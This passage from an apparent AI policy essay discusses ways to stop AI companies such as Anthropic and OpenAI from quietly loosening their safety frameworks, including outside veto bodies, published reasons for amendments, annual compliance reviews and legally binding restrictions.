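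On paper, requiring outside consent to loosen its policy would be a small step for Anthropic, because the Trust already has to approve the company's outside reviewers and any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee might already have a right of approval under the agreement with California's Attorney General, if amending a framework counts as an action on safety and security, though the Frontier Governance Framework mentions only oversight. A body with a veto could keep a bad rule in place, or approve everything if it depends on management for information, so it would need its own technical staff.

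Publishing the reasons for a change is the easiest remedy, and companies have gone further in adopting it than any other. Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length, including which parts of the old policy had failed. But its public summary of the May 2025 security change describes the new exclusion without giving a reason. A useful explanation would name the models then in testing and state whether the change affected any of them.

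About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the board approved an amendment and that the company published it on time, but the review doesn't cover whether the amendment was wise. A company that adopted a notice period or a veto in its own framework could later remove it by the same procedure as any other rule. To prevent that, the restriction would have to be in a contract, charter or law that the company can't change alone.
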